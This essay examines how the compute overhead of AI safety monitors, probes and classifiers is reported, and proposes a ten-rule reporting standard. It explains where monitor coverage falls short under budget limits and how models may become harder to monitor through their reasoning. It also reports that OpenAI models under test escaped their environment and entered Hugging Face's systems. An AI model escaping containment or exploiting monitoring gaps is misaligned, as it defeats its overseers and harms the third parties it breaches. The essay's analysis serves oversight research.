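The workload needs as much care as the protection target, because a cascade's compute depends on its escalation rate. Suppose a probe adds 0.1% to the guarded model's compute, and a large classifier behind it would add 40% if it ran on everything. The alternative is a smaller classifier that checks all traffic and adds 8%. Assume both designs reach the same protection target and all conversations are equally long.

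| Design | Ordinary traffic, 5% escalated | Suspicious traffic, 50% escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, then large classifier | 0.1 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.1% | 0.1 + 0.50 × 40 = 20.1% |
| Smaller classifier on everything | 8% | 8% |

The cascade uses about a quarter of the smaller classifier's compute on ordinary traffic, but two and a half times as much as that classifier on suspicious traffic. The two designs use the same amount of compute when the escalation rate is about 20%.

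A developer who published only the 2.1% figure would be choosing the workload that favors a cascade, and a rival selling the smaller classifier could choose the other workload. With both figures, readers can calculate the overhead for their own service. If a tenth of a service's traffic resembles the suspicious set, the escalation rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, and the overhead is 3.9%.

The suspicious set should include both real attacks and harmless requests that look dangerous, such as questions from toxicologists and security engineers. Without those harmless requests, the test would miss much of the traffic that increases a cascade's compute use in normal operation.

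### Keeping the test out of the tuning

If a developer uses the test data to adjust a safety tool's weights or its thresholds for escalating or refusing, the result shows how well the tool fits that test. Training a guardrail on the test prompts is the closest equivalent of a benchmark special.

A developer can also tune a guardrail to a test without training on it. Suppose a developer runs 20 versions of a guardrail on a test of 500 attacks, and each version would catch 90% of attacks in the long run. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 92.5% on average. In practice, the versions would share many errors, so chance would inflate the best score less, but the developer would still publish the luckiest version. The developer can avoid this by choosing the version on separate data and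 running the final test once.

Developers should also have to use the same thresholds for every workload and every detection test. Otherwise, a developer could use a strict escalation threshold on suspicious traffic to save compute, and a loose one on the set that measures detection. SPEC has a similar rule. Testers must report a "base" score, which uses one common set of optimisations for all programs. They may also report a "peak" score, which uses the best compiler settings for each program.

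### A draft rulebook for safety tools

STREAM, a standard proposed in 2025, covers how AI companies report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The 2026 guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, covers benchmark evaluations of language models. Both are mainly about measuring what a model can do, but a safety tool's overhead depends on the whole system that serves the model, so the HPC rulebooks are a closer guide for reporting it.

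A rulebook based on them could consist of ten rules:

1. State the detection and false positive rates first, and report compute only at the settings that achieved them.
2. Use the guarded model as an operator would normally run it, without the tool, as the baseline for overhead.
3. Report overhead and escalation rate separately for ordinary and suspicious traffic.
4. Fix all weights and thresholds before seeing the test data, and keep them the same for every workload.
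5. Measure speed and compute over the same complete period, at both light and full load.
6. Count every chip and all the memory that the tool occupies, and use an upper bound for anything not measured.
7. Repeat the measurement, publish the median and the spread, and include a high percentile of latency if users have to wait for the tool.
8. List every configuration tested, and give a reason for leaving out any result.
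9. Write "estimated" next to any figure that comes from a calculation instead of a measurement.
10. Name the baseline, the traffic and the level of protection wherever a saving appears, including in abstracts and announcements.

The ninth rule comes from SPEC, which requires "est." or "estimated" beside each estimated number and does not accept a footnote instead. This rule would apply to Anthropic's overhead of roughly 1% if the company calculated that figure from earlier ratios, which seems possible. The third rule would require Lin and colleagues to report a figure for suspicious traffic next to the 99.8% of calls that their cascade avoided on simple instructions.

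A rulebook also needs a way to check that people follow it. SPEC has no independent auditors and assumes that testers are honest, but any member can ask to see the raw files behind a public claim. The tester must supply them within ten working days, and their contents become public. In SPEC's own example, a company claims a score of 1,000, and a rival obtains the files, finds that the system needed 50 chips, and advertises a score of 999 with 25 chips. AI companies would probably not accept this kind of public disclosure for systems in production, but they might let a confidential auditor examine the files.

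### Objections to rulebooks

Intel's compiler supports the objection that a rulebook encourages people to tune for the test. SPEC already had a rule against such tuning, and thousands of results still benefited from the tuning. But the rulebook also made the problem easier to find, because SPEC publishes the time for each test as well as the overall score, so outsiders could see that one of the ten tests ran unusually fast. Without a written rule, Intel could also have argued that a faster result was simply a better one.

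Organisations can also replace a test before developers learn it too well. SPEC released new processor tests in May 2026, with 52 programs instead of 43, and planned to stop accepting 2017-version results for its website six months later. Guardrail tests would need replacing much more often, because attackers change their methods within weeks. Keeping some of the attacks secret would help, though developers would then have to trust whoever held them.

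Even a secret test only measures how well a tool detects attacks that someone has already written. The targets in the draft rulebook can therefore make compute comparisons fair, but meeting them doesn't show that a tool is secure. Showing that still takes red-teaming, and a developer who passed the fixed test but skipped the red-teaming would be less safe than the score suggested. This seems to be the most serious objection, because developers could come to use the test as an easier substitute for red-teaming.

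The burden on small teams is easier to reduce. SPEC (2026) charges new customers $3,000 for its processor tests, non-profit organisations $750 and accredited academic institutions nothing. On one example server, a full run of a single suite took between 5 and 10 hours. Researchers who can't follow every rule may still publish if they disclose the deviations and mark their scores as estimates. Most of the ten rules above would add little work for a team that already measures its tool properly. Collecting good attacks takes the most work, and a shared set would spare each team from doing it alone.

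If the rules offer an easier level, it can become the normal one, as happened with the Green500. Level 1 was deliberately undemanding so that more sites would take part. In November 2014, 233 of the 267 power figures on the list were still derived from other numbers, and 28 of the 34 real measurements were at Level 1, the level that let submitters choose their measurement window. An easier tier for small teams should therefore make a tool's resource use look higher when information is missing, as the upper bound for network power does.

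Vendors also have a lot of influence over the rulebooks. SPEC's processor committee includes Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia, whose chips the tests compare. At MLCommons, people from Nvidia, Dell and Krai chaired task forces that created new tests for MLPerf Inference v6.0, according to *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026). Vendors supply much of the expertise. Competition between them limits bias, because a rule that favours Nvidia costs AMD sales.

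Competition would protect a rulebook for safety tools less well. AI companies would dispute rules that made a rival's tool look more efficient, but they would all benefit from an easy detection target, because it would lower everyone's reported overhead. Organisations that don't sell models or guardrails, such as universities and government institutes, should therefore set the protection targets and hold the test data. Companies could lead on timing methods, where they have the most expertise and their interests conflict with one another's.

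A voluntary rulebook cannot make a company take part, but it lets people see which tests a company skipped, because the full list is known. After the 2026 MLPerf results came out, Kim asked AMD why it had submitted nothing for DeepSeek-R1, the most advanced model in the tests. AMD replied that it intended to submit DeepSeek results in future.

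## How cost claims affect which oversight methods are adopted

Following a rulebook for cost reports takes work. The main argument for doing that work is that bad figures lead people to choose the wrong ways of overseeing AI models. The argument has four premises:

1. People who adopt oversight methods choose under a limit on cost.
2. Reported costs influence their choice.
3. Errors in the reports lean in one direction.
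4. Adopters therefore take up some methods, and drop others, for the wrong reason.

The last premise needs its own evidence because it does not follow from the earlier ones, despite the "therefore". Adopters could face a limit and rely on reports that all err in the same direction, but still choose correctly if the errors are too small to change which method is best.

### Do adopters have a cost limit?

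The clearest statement from a company concerns Anthropic's first classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues write that the system's 23% compute overhead and 0.38% refusal rate made it less practical to deploy. Anthropic adds that the extra compute made its models more expensive to use. This is good evidence that cost mattered, but Cunningham and colleagues don't say how much each obstacle counted or what overhead would have been acceptable.

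In computer security, the limit on acceptable overhead is sometimes a specific number. Van der Kouwe and colleagues report that conference reviewers often blame flawed measurements on the pressure to publish, which leads authors to do whatever it takes to stay under fairly arbitrary thresholds, such as 5% overhead for a defence. The evidence for this pressure is second-hand, from informal discussions at reviewers' meetings. A better test would be to count published overheads just below and just above 5%. If many more papers reported 4% to 5% than 5% to 6%, the threshold would probably be affecting either what authors report or what reviewers accept.

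When a defence has to stay under a limit, the reporting errors that matter are those that change whether it passes. If the limit is 5%, reporting 5.2% as 4.8% lets the defence pass when it should fail, while reporting 1% as 0.5% is a larger relative error but doesn't change the result.

A threshold also means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of. Alfano and colleagues ran the guarded model on four GPUs and tested their probe both sharing one of those GPUs and running alone on a fifth. The last column of the table shows throughput divided by the number of GPUs.

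| Set-up with 64 users | GPUs | Throughput lost | Throughput lost per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe shares a GPU | 4 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Probe has its own GPU | 5 | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Both set-ups meet a 5% limit on lost throughput, but only the one with a separate GPU meets a 2% limit. If the limit applies to throughput per GPU, sharing a GPU meets the 5% limit and using a separate one misses it by a wide margin. Alfano and colleagues disclose all of this, and their abstract mentions the additional GPU next to the 0.6%. But someone who remembers only the 0.6% could choose the set-up that needs more hardware. An operator might reduce that set-up's loss per GPU by letting one extra GPU serve several copies of the model. With eight copies, the loss would be about 3.6% if the probe kept up, which Alfano and colleagues did not test. Sharing a GPU, however, raised the median wait for the first token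 from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

OpenAI's statements suggest that the limit on how much compute a large developer will use for oversight can change. Its Safety Reasoner tool reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and gives this tool a lot of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. OpenAI finds this kind of reasoning too compute-intensive to extend easily to all content, so in areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out the relevant content and Safety Reasoner reviews only that.

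OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a different system, which monitors models that use tools, has an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, though this varies substantially between workloads. If safety reasoning takes 16 of every 100 units of compute, its overhead on the other 84 is 19% (16 / 84), so the 16% and 20% figures are closer than they look.

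OpenAI expanded this monitoring after two events. In July 2026, models it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, early results suggested that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's framework. Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools, and for all other use of Astra with tools.

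OpenAI thus accepted an overhead of about 20%, close to the 23% that had limited deployment at Anthropic. But Anthropic's classifiers checked ordinary customers' conversations. OpenAI's figure reflected internal research, and customers would not pay for it, according to a spokesperson cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI later added monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls "significant compute cost". It has not disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored a tenth, the 20% overhead would add only 2% to the total.

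Training costs influenced Google DeepMind's choice of probe in its work on Gemini. The probes had to handle inputs of up to a million tokens, and training on such long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that a probe trained on long inputs had the lowest test error of any probe, at 2.38%. For further experiments, the researchers instead selected a new design that they had trained only on short inputs, with an error of 2.64%. Saving most of the training cost probably justified the small increase in error. The researchers based this choice on costs they had incurred themselves, so no misleading report was involved.

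Cost can also affect oversight by influencing which model a developer chooses. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor through its written reasoning. The smaller model needs more compute to run, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A developer who picks the larger model because it is cheaper to run makes oversight harder, and figures for the monitor's overhead don't include this effect.

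A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could become less useful as models change, even if its overhead stays low. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes a method that reduces the compute needed for each prompt but leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language, where people can't easily read it. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some architecture changes make models better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

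Adopters clearly care about cost, but the large developers don't seem to use a fixed percentage as a limit. The difference between a 1% and a 4% cost may determine whether a company with thin margins adopts a method, but may matter little to one willing to spend 20%.

### Do reported costs influence the choice?

Some of the advice researchers give adopters depends directly on cost. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared ways for OpenAI to monitor text with a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, and to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

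The simplest method was to show the model a passage and ask whether it contained, say, violence. A plain probe read the activations that the model had already computed. A "prompted" probe read the activations after the model had seen the passage together with the question. The remaining method put a probe on a sparse autoencoder, which Tillman and Mossing first had to train on about 144 billion tokens. Their recommendations come to this:

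| What the adopter has | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Compute at run time, but few labelled examples | Ask the model |
| Compute at run time and plenty of labelled examples | Prompted probe |
| Compute for training and plenty of examples, but little compute at run time | Probe on a sparse autoencoder |
| Plenty of examples, but little compute of either kind | Plain probe |

An adopter who misjudges a method's overhead can easily choose the wrong method. The word "probe" makes this more likely because it covers methods with very different overheads. A plain probe adds almost no arithmetic, but a prompted probe makes the model read the whole conversation again in a new format, which roughly doubles the arithmetic, though not the running time. Someone who has read that probes add almost no overhead could adopt a prompted probe and find that its overhead in FLOPs is close to 100%.

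Tillman and Mossing also chose their prompt format to save compute. Putting the question both before and after the passage worked slightly better than putting it only after, but they used the second format for their main experiments. If the question comes first, the model has to process the passage again for every category of harm. With N categories, a passage of n tokens and a question of s tokens, that takes about N × (n + s) tokens, not counting the copy of the question at the start. If the question comes only at the end, the model can reuse its computation on the passage, and the total is n + N × s. For ten categories, a 2,000-token conversation and a 50-token question, the totals are 20,500 tokens with the question in both places and 2,500 with it only at the end.

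Tillman and Mossing's study shows that good advice depends on cost, but it doesn't show that anyone has followed the advice. They describe compute only as limited or available and don't measure how much each method adds. They also left out monitors trained for a single task, though they mention anecdotal evidence that a much smaller model of this kind matched or slightly beat their best methods at detecting harassment and violence. An adopter who reads only the recommendations could miss what may be the best option.

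There is some evidence that conclusions about cost spread without their caveats. The Gemini researchers cite two Anthropic studies as evidence that probes are promising and cost-effective, although the 2025 study used assumed compute figures. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research round-up posted on the forum LessWrong, then concluded from Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's 2026 papers that probes offer a favorable trade-off between cost and robustness. Readers who rely on such summaries may judge a method's cost without seeing how it was measured.

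One objection is that the companies running the largest models don't have to trust published figures. Anthropic tried its new classifiers on a month of production traffic, and Alfano and colleagues timed their probe in the software that serves their own model. If a published overhead is wrong by a factor of four, a company that runs this kind of test should discover the error before relying on the method.

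Other adopters have much less opportunity to check cost claims. A small company can time a guardrail that comes ready to install, but it can measure a probe's overhead only after building the probe into its serving software, which is most of the effort. A regulator deciding whether to require a certain kind of monitoring can't test it on a private model. If companies overstate the cost, the requirement may look unreasonable, and if developers understate it, small companies may be unable to comply. Funders have to judge a project before the tool exists.

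Researchers are perhaps the most exposed to misleading overhead claims, because they choose what to develop from what others have published. Van der Kouwe and colleagues argue that reporting an unrealistically low overhead can keep later work from being published, since a competing defence with sound measurements will look worse. It may also encourage later authors to make the same mistakes to compete. If this happens in AI safety, some of the better methods will never be developed, so even a large company that takes careful measurements of its own won't be able to test them.

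The objection still narrows the argument considerably. The companies best able to check cost claims also oversee the most capable models, so the harm is more likely to affect smaller deployments, public rules and the direction of research than the final choice of a monitor at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Which way do the errors lean?

The security survey doesn't show that published overheads are generally too low, so the argument that they are biased in favour of new methods rests largely on incentives. A developer who has spent a year on a new method wants its overhead to look low and the alternative's to look high.

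The Gemini researchers, for example, write that checking every interaction with a second, comparably capable language model could double the cost. The claim is reasonable for a comparably capable model, but without that condition it would greatly overstate the cost of most separate guardrails, including Anthropic's first classifiers.

Measurements of early versions of a safety tool often overstate its eventual overhead. Lin and colleagues' first working version of the simplest PGuard monitor reduced throughput by 2.42%, and the optimised version reduced it by 0.76%. A company that limits throughput loss to 2% would have rejected the first version and accepted the second, although both do the same job. The early figure was accurate and would mislead only readers who assumed that later versions would have the same overhead.

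Companies can also have reasons to overstate costs. A company that doesn't want to deploy a safeguard can cite a high cost, and one that wants credit for caution may also prefer a large figure. Nothing in the statements by Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that either company has inflated its costs, but outsiders can't check OpenAI's 20% figure any more easily than Anthropic's 1%.

Researchers can limit the harm from inaccurate cost estimates by making sure that any remaining error works against their own conclusion. The Gemini researchers compared the large Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage of a cascade. They did not count Pro's reasoning tokens, which made Pro look cheaper than it is. Flash still gave better results at every level of cost, so a more accurate estimate would strengthen the case for it.

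Errors in cost reports therefore seem to favour whatever the person reporting wants others to choose, which in research papers is usually the new method. The strength of this tendency is unknown, but it seems wrong to say that cost reports as a whole understate the cost of safety.

If every developer reported half the true overhead, adopters would still rank the methods correctly by overhead, but they would run over budget. If only the developers of new methods did this, adopters would also rank the methods wrongly.

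### When an error changes the choice

Suppose a company can use at most 2% of its compute for oversight. Method A catches 90% of attacks, and its developer reports an overhead of 1%. Method B catches 80% and has an actual overhead of 2%. The company picks A because it seems to catch more attacks with less compute. A would exceed the company's limit only if its actual overhead were more than double the reported figure.

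A actually costs 4%. The company can't go over its budget, so it runs A on only half its traffic. If attacks are spread evenly across traffic, it catches 45% of them, whereas B would have caught 80%.

In general, with a budget b, a true cost c and a detection rate d, the share of attacks caught is

d × min(1, b / c).

The table applies this to method A with the budget fixed at 2%.

| True cost of A | Traffic covered | Attacks caught | Better choice |
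|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 90% | A |
| 2% | 100% | 90% | A |
| 2.25% | 89% | 80% | Equal |
| 3% | 67% | 60% | B |
| 4% | 50% | 45% | B |

A's developer can understate the cost by a factor of two without harm, because A still fits the budget. Choosing A is wrong only if the true cost exceeds 2.25%.

The error also matters less when the budget is larger. If A costs 4% and the company can spend 4%, A is the better choice because it can cover everything. Between about 3.6% and 4%, A alone still beats B alone. With a budget of 3%, the best plan is to use A on half the traffic and B on the other half, which catches 85%. A company that responds to the true cost by raising its budget, as OpenAI has been willing to do, pays more but gets full protection.

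The company may also know where attacks are likely. If it runs A on the riskier half of its traffic, and that half contains 70% of the attacks, A catches 63% of all attacks. To match B, that half would have to contain about 89% of the attacks. This is possible for a service where only a few customers use dangerous tools, but unlikely for a general chatbot.

The mistake is worse when attackers can try again. Each attempt has a 55% chance of getting past A, which checks half the traffic, and a 20% chance of getting past B. If attempts are independent and the company doesn't ban anyone, an attacker who tries three times has about a 91% chance (1 − 0.45³) of succeeding at least once against A and about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) against B.

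Now suppose the error goes the other way. A's developer reports 4% for a slow prototype, and the finished version costs only 1%. The company picks B and catches 80% of attacks when it could have caught 90%. Losing 10 percentage points is less serious than losing 35, but the mistake is likely to last longer. A company that adopts a method with an understated cost will notice when the budget runs out after covering half the traffic, but a company that rejects a method usually has no reason to measure it again. After three and a half months, the company misled by the overstated cost will have missed as many extra attacks as it would miss in one month with the understated cost.

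Two methods often differ so much in cost that a reporting error would not change which one is adopted. Even if the Gemini researchers had understated their probes' cost by a factor of 100, the probes would still be more than 100 times cheaper than a language model doing the same job. Errors matter most when two methods have similar costs, or when a method's true cost is just above what the adopter can afford.

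### Whether it has happened

No published case appears to show that a misleading cost report caused anyone to adopt the wrong oversight method or drop the right one. The harm is inferred from incentives, known reporting flaws and examples like the one above.

Van der Kouwe and colleagues come closest to claiming that a wrong overhead figure has made a good computer security defence lose out to a worse one. They warn that faulty measurements could at worst "poison" a whole area of research, and the mechanism they describe is plausible, but they don't identify an example. Cost is documented to have limited the deployment of Anthropic's first classifiers, but nothing suggests that the reported 23% overhead was wrong.

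At the time of the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI was not monitoring all the work in which its models used tools. OpenAI says it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, and it does not cite the cost of monitoring as a reason. Even if cost had been the reason, the decision would count as the missing case only if OpenAI had relied on a wrong cost figure.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that the harm is rare. Companies seldom explain why they rejected a safety method, and a method that nobody adopts leaves no results to compare. Documenting a case would require an adopter's record of the overhead it expected and measured, the alternatives it rejected, and what happened to coverage when the overhead figures didn't match. Companies that test tools before deploying them should already have much of this information. They could publish the ratio of measured to expected overhead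 for each tool without revealing either figure.
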